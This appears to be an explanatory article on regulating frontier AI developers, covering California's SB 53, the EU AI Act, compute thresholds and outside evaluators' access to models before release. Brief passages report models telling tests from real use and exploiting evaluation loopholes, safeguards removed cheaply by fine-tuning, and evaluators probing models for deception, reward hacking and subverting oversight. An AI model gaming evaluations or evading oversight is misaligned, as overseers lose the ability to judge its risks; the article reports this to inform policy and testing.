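# Regulating AI developers: pre-release testing, capability evaluation, transparency duties and the limits of their reach

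## What developer-focused AI regulation is and what it assumes

Supply-side regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) places legal duties on the companies that build and release AI models. Such a rule may require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, publish a safety policy, or tell a government office when something goes wrong. Many other AI laws apply instead to those who use AI, such as an employer that screens job applicants with an algorithm or a campaign that circulates a fake video of its opponent.

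Supply-side laws deal with general-purpose models, like those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, which can write code, summarise a contract or answer a question about virology. Researchers and lawmakers call the most capable models of their time frontier models. These laws concentrate on frontier models, though each law defines them differently.

A developer trains a model and releases it. A deployer builds the model into a product or uses it inside an organisation. A bank that runs its customer chatbot on another company's model is a deployer. OpenAI is both, because it trains models and sells ChatGPT. California enacted SB 53, its frontier AI law, in September 2025. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, said the law was unusual because it targeted developers rather than deployers. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists developers as one of seven possible targets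 of regulation. Chip makers, cloud-computing companies and data suppliers are upstream of developers, while deployers, enabling platforms and end users are downstream.

### One model from training to use

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes building a frontier model as a series of overlapping stages. The company first collects and cleans an enormous body of text, images and other data. It then runs pre-training, in which tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process that data for weeks or months to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

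Legal duties can begin when a developer starts training a model. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) counts a company as a "frontier developer" once it has started to train a large enough model. The guidelines to the European Union's AI Act, as quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, treat a model's life as beginning "at the start of the large pre-training run". Once a company knows its model will cross the Act's upper size threshold, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks. At this stage nobody can say much about what the model will be able to do, so a rule can require notice, security and planning, but it can hardly require a judgment of how dangerous the model is.

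In the next stage, post-training, the company trains the base model further on chosen examples, rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, alternating this with tests until the results meet its specifications. Much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from this stage. A rule on capability evaluation, meaning a test of what the model can do at its best, also fits naturally here because the company now has a model to test and can still change it cheaply.

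Companies often deploy a model internally, for their own staff to use, before any customer has access. A law that applies only from public release misses this internal deployment. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The EU's wording is narrower. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, internal use counts as placing a model on the market when it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. This leaves it unclear whether the rule covers a model that a company uses only to speed up its own research.

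Before release, the company usually wraps the model in other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful inputs and outputs. The resulting AI system can be more capable than the bare model. Companies release models in two main ways. They can keep the weights on their own computers and sell access through an API, an interface through which customers send requests and receive answers, or they can publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. California and the EU cover both routes. Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model once it lets outsiders run it, alter it, copy it or build it into their own software, and the developer must publish a transparency report by then. Giving the model to an outside evaluator for testing does not count as deployment. The Commission's list of ways to place a model on the market includes APIs, downloads,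 cloud services and integration into applications.

After a model is released, other people change it. A hospital might fine-tune it (train it a little further) on medical records, and someone else might fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. It can be unclear when the person making the change becomes a developer, with a developer's duties. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer (2024), in *Global AI Governance*, found two readings of the AI Act. Under the first, any fine-tuning makes the modifier a provider, the Act's word for developer, with duties limited to the change. Under the second, which they prefer, the modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's risks. Under the Commission's later guidelines, which do not bind the courts, the test instead depends on computing power, and a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of what went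 into the original model.

A numerical threshold gives companies certainty, but Hacker and colleagues, discussing an earlier Californian proposal to set one at $10 million of fine-tuning, had already pointed out that someone can change what a model is safe for without spending much. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which small teams with access to the weights removed safeguards cheaply. Such a team would use far less than a third of the original computing power, so the guidelines would not ordinarily treat it as a provider.

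Deployers and end users come last in the sequence. Consumer law, professional rules, criminal law and most rules on particular uses of AI apply at this stage. The developer can still have duties, chiefly to monitor the model and report serious incidents.

### Two neighbouring terms

Bernardi and colleagues use the term "capability-modifying interventions" for much the same approach. They describe a causal chain in which a developer creates a capability, the capability spreads to users, somebody uses it, an initial harm follows, and the harm has wider effects. In their example, a criminal uses a general-purpose model to write personalised phishing emails, gains access to an arms manufacturer's files and sells them to a foreign state. Capability-modifying interventions act on the first two links. The developer might train the model to refuse, or offer it only through an API and close abusive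 accounts. Bernardi and colleagues call interventions later in the chain "adaptation", such as training the manufacturer's staff to recognise phishing or limiting who can open the sensitive files.

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses "model-level governance" to mean measures informed by a model's capability profile, including tests for dangerous capabilities, security for the model's weights, and safety training.

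Supply-side regulation is a category of law defined by who bears the duty, though it overlaps heavily with both capability modification and model-level governance. A company that voluntarily delays a release is modifying capabilities, in Bernardi and colleagues' sense, without any regulation. SB 53 imposes a supply-side duty by protecting employees who report dangers at frontier developers, but Goemans and colleagues place whistleblower protection outside model-level governance because it does not depend on what any model can do. The difference matters in practice because a law can place duties on a company's conduct as well as on its product. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want legislators to go much further in regulating conduct, with statutes that cover large developers rather than individual models.

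### Why lawmakers chose the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier AI developers, few enough for a small agency to know each one. Deployers operate in every sector of the economy. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that regulating only the uses of AI can still burden developers, because compliance costs discourage customers from adopting the technology.

Few companies develop the most capable models because training them is expensive, but the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls over time. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that took an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. A law that applies at a fixed level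 of ability will therefore cover more and more companies, until supervising them becomes impractical. A law that applies only to the most capable models at any given time avoids this problem, but it doesn't cover older abilities as they become common.

Developers also know what data went into a model, how they trained it and what their own tests found. A government without equally skilled staff can set standards and review results while leaving much of the technical work to specialists. In *Recital 101*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, the EU reasons that companies building products on a model need to understand its abilities and limits, and that the provider is the one in a position to explain them. California's legislators found in SB 53 that the major developers had already begun publishing safety policies voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough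 for the public to rely on their reports.

Relying on the developer's knowledge is risky because the company with the best information also has the most to lose from an unfavourable result. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that developers may tune models to pass the required tests without making them safer. The case for outside testing and for penalties on false statements rests largely on this conflict of interest.

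The remaining reason is that a repair to a model can reach all the products built on it at once. Curl and Rozenshtein note that if a model leaks its training data under a certain kind of prompt, every one of those products may have the same flaw. Acting early matters even more when the harm is irreversible. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026), a paper otherwise critical of the approach, grants that someone who worries mainly about irreversible mistakes has good grounds to focus on developers.

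But a change to the model also affects everyone who was using it well. Bernardi and colleagues note that removing virology knowledge from a model, or blocking questions about it, might hinder a would-be bioterrorist but would also hinder students and scientists who work on disease. A deployer can often draw finer distinctions, because it knows who its users are and what they are trying to do. Curl and Rozenshtein see a fairness problem in holding a developer liable for one failed application among hundreds that it neither built nor foresaw. *Final Authority in AI Governance* objects that leaving the decisive judgments to the provider concentrates power and gives the provider "authority without consequence".

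These objections are strongest for everyday harms, such as a biased hiring tool, where the setting matters more than the model. They are weaker for the main dangers named in frontier laws, such as help with a biological weapon. In those cases one user's success could be catastrophic, and the developer of a general-purpose chatbot is also its only deployer.

### From the 2023 order to the 2026 order

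In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the government. Days later, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models; these are now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. That September Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and created a duty of reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm. President Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to a law-firm note on Mondaq. In California, SB 53 followed the report of an expert group Newsom had convened. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's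 analysis of *SB 53* (2025) calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and centred on transparency. Newsom signed it in September 2025, a month after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply; the European Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines began in August 2026. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois had approved its own bill by mid-2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. CSIS finds that the heaviest state proposals failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law. Federal policy shifted again after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. In June Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the *Federal Register*, which sets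 up voluntary government access to such models before release and disclaims any licensing requirement.

### Three assumptions

All of these measures assume that the developer is within the regulator's jurisdiction, but for most governments it is not. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) studies places that host no frontier developer and so cannot regulate a model during development, although they may still influence how companies deploy it. A country can write rules for foreign companies that sell to its residents, as the EU does. Hacker and colleagues doubt that small states can enforce such rules, because the people responsible and the company's assets are usually abroad.

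Pre-release duties also assume that testers can identify a model's dangers before its release. Goemans and colleagues use the term "elicitation failure" for when developers cannot draw out abilities that users later find, and they expect it to become more common as users add tools, software and computing power after release. Tests have also become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

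The last assumption is that the developer keeps control of the model afterwards. A company that serves its model through an API can add a filter, correct a fault or cut off a customer, but it can do none of this to a copy on somebody else's computer. Even when a model is available only through an API, a competitor can collect its answers and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A developer can also lose control of a model without deciding to publish it. Meta at first gave the weights of Llama only to researchers who asked for them, but the weights leaked online within a week.

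## Deciding which developers and models the rules cover

A law on frontier developers has to define who they are before anyone knows what the next model can do. Lawmakers can base the definition on the computing power used in training, the model's test results, the company's size and spending, or a combination of these. Most laws so far start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication.

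### The tests in the EU, California, New York and Illinois

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model ordinarily counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can produce text, speech, images or video. The heavier duties apply to models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP.

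This is only a presumption. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results, the number of parameters (weights) and the number of users. It can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

California sets its threshold ten times higher, with SB 53 defining a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a company with gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The statute counts affiliates' revenue, so a company cannot avoid these duties by splitting itself up. A start-up with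 little revenue that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations has to publish a report when it releases the model, but it doesn't need the full safety framework required of large developers.

The vetoed SB 1047 combined the same 10²⁶ figure with a training cost of more than $100 million (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also used a spending test, covering companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that replaced this test with California's $500 million revenue threshold and kept the 10²⁶ threshold for models.

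Illinois followed with SB 315, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists as enacted alongside the California and New York laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three laws with a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, and finds that the bill largely shares their definitions of "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". The three state laws therefore cover nearly the same few companies, while the EU's threshold covers a wider group.

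### Counting the operations

For a language model, engineers usually estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Many current models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for these N is the number of active parameters.

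Take a model with 500 billion active parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A model trained with 6 × 10^25 floating-point operations has used six times the EU's compute threshold and 60 percent of California's. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission, but this model alone would not make it a frontier developer in California.

A regulator can check the figure against the hardware. Suppose the developer used 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and ran them at 40 percent of capacity. Together they would perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and finish the run in about 87 days. If the developer's records show that the chips ran for 150 days, the total would be just over 10²⁶, and the regulator would have reason to question the figure.

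The formula covers only pre-training. SB 53 also counts the computing used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks and the developer's software rewards the successful attempts. The AI Act's recitals count all computing meant to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another model).

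In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that post-training took 10 to 20 percent of total training compute. At 20 percent, the example model would reach 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below California's threshold. To cross it, the developer would have to use two-thirds as much compute for post-training as for pre-training.

Companies that modify another developer's model have more leeway. Under the Commission's one-third rule, another company could ordinarily use almost 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the example model without taking on a provider's duties. That is nearly twice the amount that brings a new model under the EU's stricter rules.

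It is sometimes unclear how much computing counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count a run twice if it failed and had to restart from an earlier checkpoint, and whether to count computing used on an experimental technique that added nothing to the model's ability. Counting would be even harder for a model that keeps learning after release, because all the computing used to run it might count as training. If states answer these questions differently, the same model could be a frontier model in one state but not in another, even though both statutes set the same threshold.

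### Most Claude models fall below California's line

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. The disclosure raises the question of whether California's frontier law still covers one of the world's leading developers.

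SB 53 probably does cover Anthropic. One model above the threshold is enough, even if it is unreleased, and the word "most" in the statement leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded the threshold. Anthropic easily passes the revenue test, and in December 2025 it published a compliance framework for SB 53, which suggests that it considers itself covered.

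The law's coverage of individual models is weaker because it requires transparency reports only for *frontier* models. If Anthropic trained a Claude model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the law would not require a report on it, even if it outperformed a rival's model trained with twice as many. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but its reports on the smaller ones may be voluntary.

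Much depends on what Anthropic counted. backslashN cites a clarification on X by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. It is still unclear whether it includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, or to train a larger model whose outputs were used to train a smaller one. SB 53 does not expressly mention either. The disclosure changes less in the EU, because a model trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP can still exceed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

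A regulator who wants to know which models a compute threshold covers needs the developer's own records, because outsiders can't reliably work out how much compute a model took. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, but now thinks several of them took less than 10²⁶. Kaplan writes that public estimates have typically been too high.

### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

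Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that rate holds, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and fall below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months. The example model's abilities, which take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, would take 10²⁵ after a year.

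Computing is also getting cheaper, which causes the opposite problem. According to the Carnegie Endowment, critics of SB 1047 warned that a fixed threshold could come to cover routine models while missing smaller ones with worrying abilities. Lawmakers cannot fix both faults by moving the threshold, because raising it would miss more of the smaller models and lowering it would cover more of the routine ones.

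An early example came within weeks of Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet SB 1047 almost certainly would not have covered it. Its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects a few months later. Such models also improve with more computing time to answer a question, and a threshold on training compute does not account for that gain.

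In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) used the scores of more than 5,000 openly available language models on six benchmarks to measure how large a model had to be to reach a given average. The size needed to average 35 percent fell about tenfold in a year, when the best model on the list averaged 52 percent. Developers may have tuned some of these models to the benchmarks, as Puri acknowledges, so the gain in useful ability could be smaller.

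Puri then estimated the computing needed to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters, basing the scale of each campaign on a real case. Ten Nvidia V100s, an older chip, would be enough for any of them and cost a few thousand dollars in total second-hand. Nobody has fully shown that models this small can carry out every such campaign well, but researchers whom Puri cites found that a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human comparison group.

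Models of this size usually fall below both the EU's threshold for systemic risk and the American states' threshold for frontier models. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is enough for the model to count as general-purpose in the EU but only about a third of the systemic-risk threshold. Its developer would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Tighter limits on computing would not solve the problem either. Puri found that ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures or training a recommendation engine, takes more computing than the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop that work.

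The harms Puri studied are serious but mostly familiar, and most are already crimes. Frontier laws aim at rarer, larger harms. If the abilities that enable those harms continue to appear first in the most expensive models, a compute threshold still gives regulators some time before cheap models have them too, though at sixfold a year that time is short.

### Why legislators still use compute

The case for compute thresholds is mainly practical. A company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, because it has to reserve the chips and electricity. A regulator can therefore identify the companies it should talk to before the model exists, which it could not do by testing finished models. Someone with access to chip records and the length of the training run can fairly easily detect a false figure. Most small companies can also tell immediately that the law does not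 apply to them.

Defenders of compute thresholds treat them as a first filter that selects models for closer examination, which then determines how dangerous each model is. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, supporters of SB 1047 made this argument and described 10²⁶ as a rough way to pick out the generation after GPT-4. No research had found that models become dangerous at that number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Newsom's expert group, favoured compute over other measures of a model's cost but recommended combining it with other criteria.

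Compute works fairly well as a filter at the top of the market and poorly just below it. A sharp line also gives companies a reason to stay under it. Brookings reports that critics worry SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff", with firms keeping their training runs just below 10²⁶ or arranging their business to avoid $500 million in revenue. Kaplan's disclosure shows that a developer can keep many of its models under the line and remain at the frontier. It is not evidence that firms do this to avoid the rules, because Anthropic would have good reason to save computing regardless of the law.

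The EU's approach handles such cases better, since the Commission can designate a capable model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. But developers below that threshold cannot be sure whether their models will be designated, and the regulator needs enough technical staff to notice which models deserve it.

### Using measured capability as the trigger

A law could drop the proxy and cover any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests. The June 2026 US executive order does something similar for its voluntary programme, using a classified benchmark of cyber capability. Testing for dangerous abilities comes closest to what lawmakers care about, and improvements in efficiency do not weaken it.

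But someone has to run the tests first, usually the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company would have an incentive not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring it under the law. They add that researchers still disagree about which abilities matter and how to measure them, particularly abilities such as a model's tendency to deceive. A law that depends on settling these questions cannot easily help researchers settle them. A duty to test that is triggered by something other than the results removes part of the incentive not to look.

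One general measure is pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text before post-training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks to using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect anything a model gains from reinforcement learning, so a law based on loss alone would have missed much of what set o1 apart.

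### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose covering companies according to how much they spend. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is one that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They stress that the amount is only an illustration.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. Many financial rules depend on the size of the institution, because its products change quickly and a failure in its processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug regulators instead approve one product at a time, because a drug does not change once it leaves the factory. They argue that a widely used AI system is more like a bank's product than a drug.

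Regulating companies rather than models also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers adjust their models constantly, so a law based on models has to specify which adjustments require a new report. A law based on companies can require reports at regular intervals and before any major decision. It can also cover dangers that don't come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples include a stolen training method, an employee who sabotages safety systems, and a group of small models that are more dangerous together than separately.

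A spending test would easily cover today's leading developers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, published by the research group Epoch AI, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 billion about every nine days. Some of that pays for serving customers, which the sample definition would exclude. But the same analysis gives only $433 million for all of 2023, when Anthropic was already building advanced models. A $1 billion threshold might have missed the company then, so a spending threshold needs updating too, though perhaps less often than a compute threshold.

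Companies could try to evade the rules by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could deal with this, because banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and because so few firms are at the frontier that an evasion would be obvious. SB 53 similarly counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates. But a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell could train the most capable model in the world and still escape the duties that SB 53 reserves for large developers, because its revenue would be too low.

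The more serious weakness is that spending is a poor measure of danger once dangerous abilities become cheap. A small company that builds on published methods could produce a risky model for far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no "very good answer" for models behind the frontier. They still want special rules for the largest companies, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first.

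Their essay also allows for a mixed test, and California's legislature now has one before it. SB 27, introduced in December 2026, would limit how much of its computing a "very large frontier developer" may use for AI research. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say the term covers developers that spend more than $1 billion on frontier research over twelve months and have at least one model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors. Because the spending test excludes small firms, the bill can use a compute threshold as low as the EU's. By Kaplan's figures, that threshold is also much less likely than 10²⁶ FLOP to miss a leading developer.

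The set of companies SB 53 covers may also change. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) includes the question of which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it puts the law into practice. A state report that Newsom released the same month recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). That would bring in the small developers that SB 53's thresholds miss, but the state would have to supervise many more companies than the handful the law covers now.

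## Getting access to a model before release

A frontier model stays on its developer's computers until release, so an outside tester needs either the developer's consent or a legal right of access. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission such a right. The Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, through an API or with its source code, if documents leave doubt about whether the provider complies or if it is investigating systemic risk. This power covers particular investigations, and providers don't have to submit every model for testing before release. In the United States and Britain, governments test frontier models under voluntary agreements, whose terms largely determine what a test can find.

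### What the two sides have to settle

The developer and the tester first choose which version of the model to test. A version with its usual refusals may decline to help with a cyberattack even if it could, so a tester who wants to measure ability needs a version without the refusals and filters. To find out whether a member of the public could get the same help, the tester needs the version that customers will use.

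Developers and testers also have to agree on how deep the access goes. An API gives testers much the same access as a customer has. If the developer also shows them the model's raw reasoning, the working text it writes before it answers, they can look for passages about whether the task is a test or whether to hide something. Checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, help them find when a behaviour first appeared. With the weights, they can train the model further or examine its internal activity. They need access to documents and staff for questions that testing the model cannot answer, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every team that uses it.

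The agreement then sets how long the testers have, what they must keep secret and who may publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two good reasons for some secrecy: some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Government testers also bring a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that attackers could target federal systems that hold sensitive details of many companies' models.

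Under the arrangements described below, a tester that gets a bad result can tell the company, and sometimes the public. No published term lets the tester stop the release, although several current proposals would give a government that power.

### Government testers

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased.

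Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards so that it can measure abilities ordinary customers would not see. Its agreements also allow testing in classified settings and let experts from other agencies take part. NIST mentions "driving voluntary product improvements" in the announcement but does not name the models or describe any improvement. The figure of 40 is therefore evidence that developers cooperate, but not of how much the testing has changed their products.

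The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers. Three more developers were added in May, but Meta was not among them.

Britain's AISI also depends on developers' consent. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In a December 2026 letter to a House of Commons committee, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland said the company still works with AISI on the safety and security of its models (White, 2026).

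### METR inside Anthropic

Evaluators who only test a nearly finished model see little of the company that built it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. In October the company announced that it had begun giving this access, starting with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

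*Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the detailed terms of METR's access. METR's team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, without revealing the removed information.

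Anthropic had wider rights over at least one of METR's publications that autumn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published three weeks after the October announcement, states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR may have agreed to those terms earlier. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it.

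Readers outside the company cannot check such findings. METR published a second report at the same time, on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The House of Commons committee asked the company about the redactions. White replied that the missing information could accelerate other AI developers and declined to supply it even to the committee, but accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

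In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written before Anthropic published its terms, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit.

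METR's review is some evidence that these ties have not stopped it from raising concerns. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, but banks cannot remove those examiners.

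### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. The same month, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. These include time for the company to fix problems before findings are published, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that others could exploit, but there is less reason for one when the finding concerns the company's own conduct.

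In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or work against their developers; Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and METR. Each has its own task and its own access.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting oversight, whether tests can draw out such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). METR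 will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Tester | What it can examine | What the developer controls |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, at five companies | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Whether to take part and whether to change the product |
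| METR, at Anthropic | Internal tools, and information from staff | Redactions in set categories, and whether the arrangement continues |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Redactions, and which staff can speak freely to the team |
| METR, at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | The choice of run and the limits of access |
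| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected internal tests and safety documents | Extra access, approval of Transluce's staff, redactions, and a ban on publishing results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | The findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research cannot publish a claim based only on what OpenAI's staff say in conversation. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo needs formal confirmation from OpenAI or independent evidence, such as the system's logs, before publishing this. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

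Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the access falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce calls its own access "not comparable" to an employee's.

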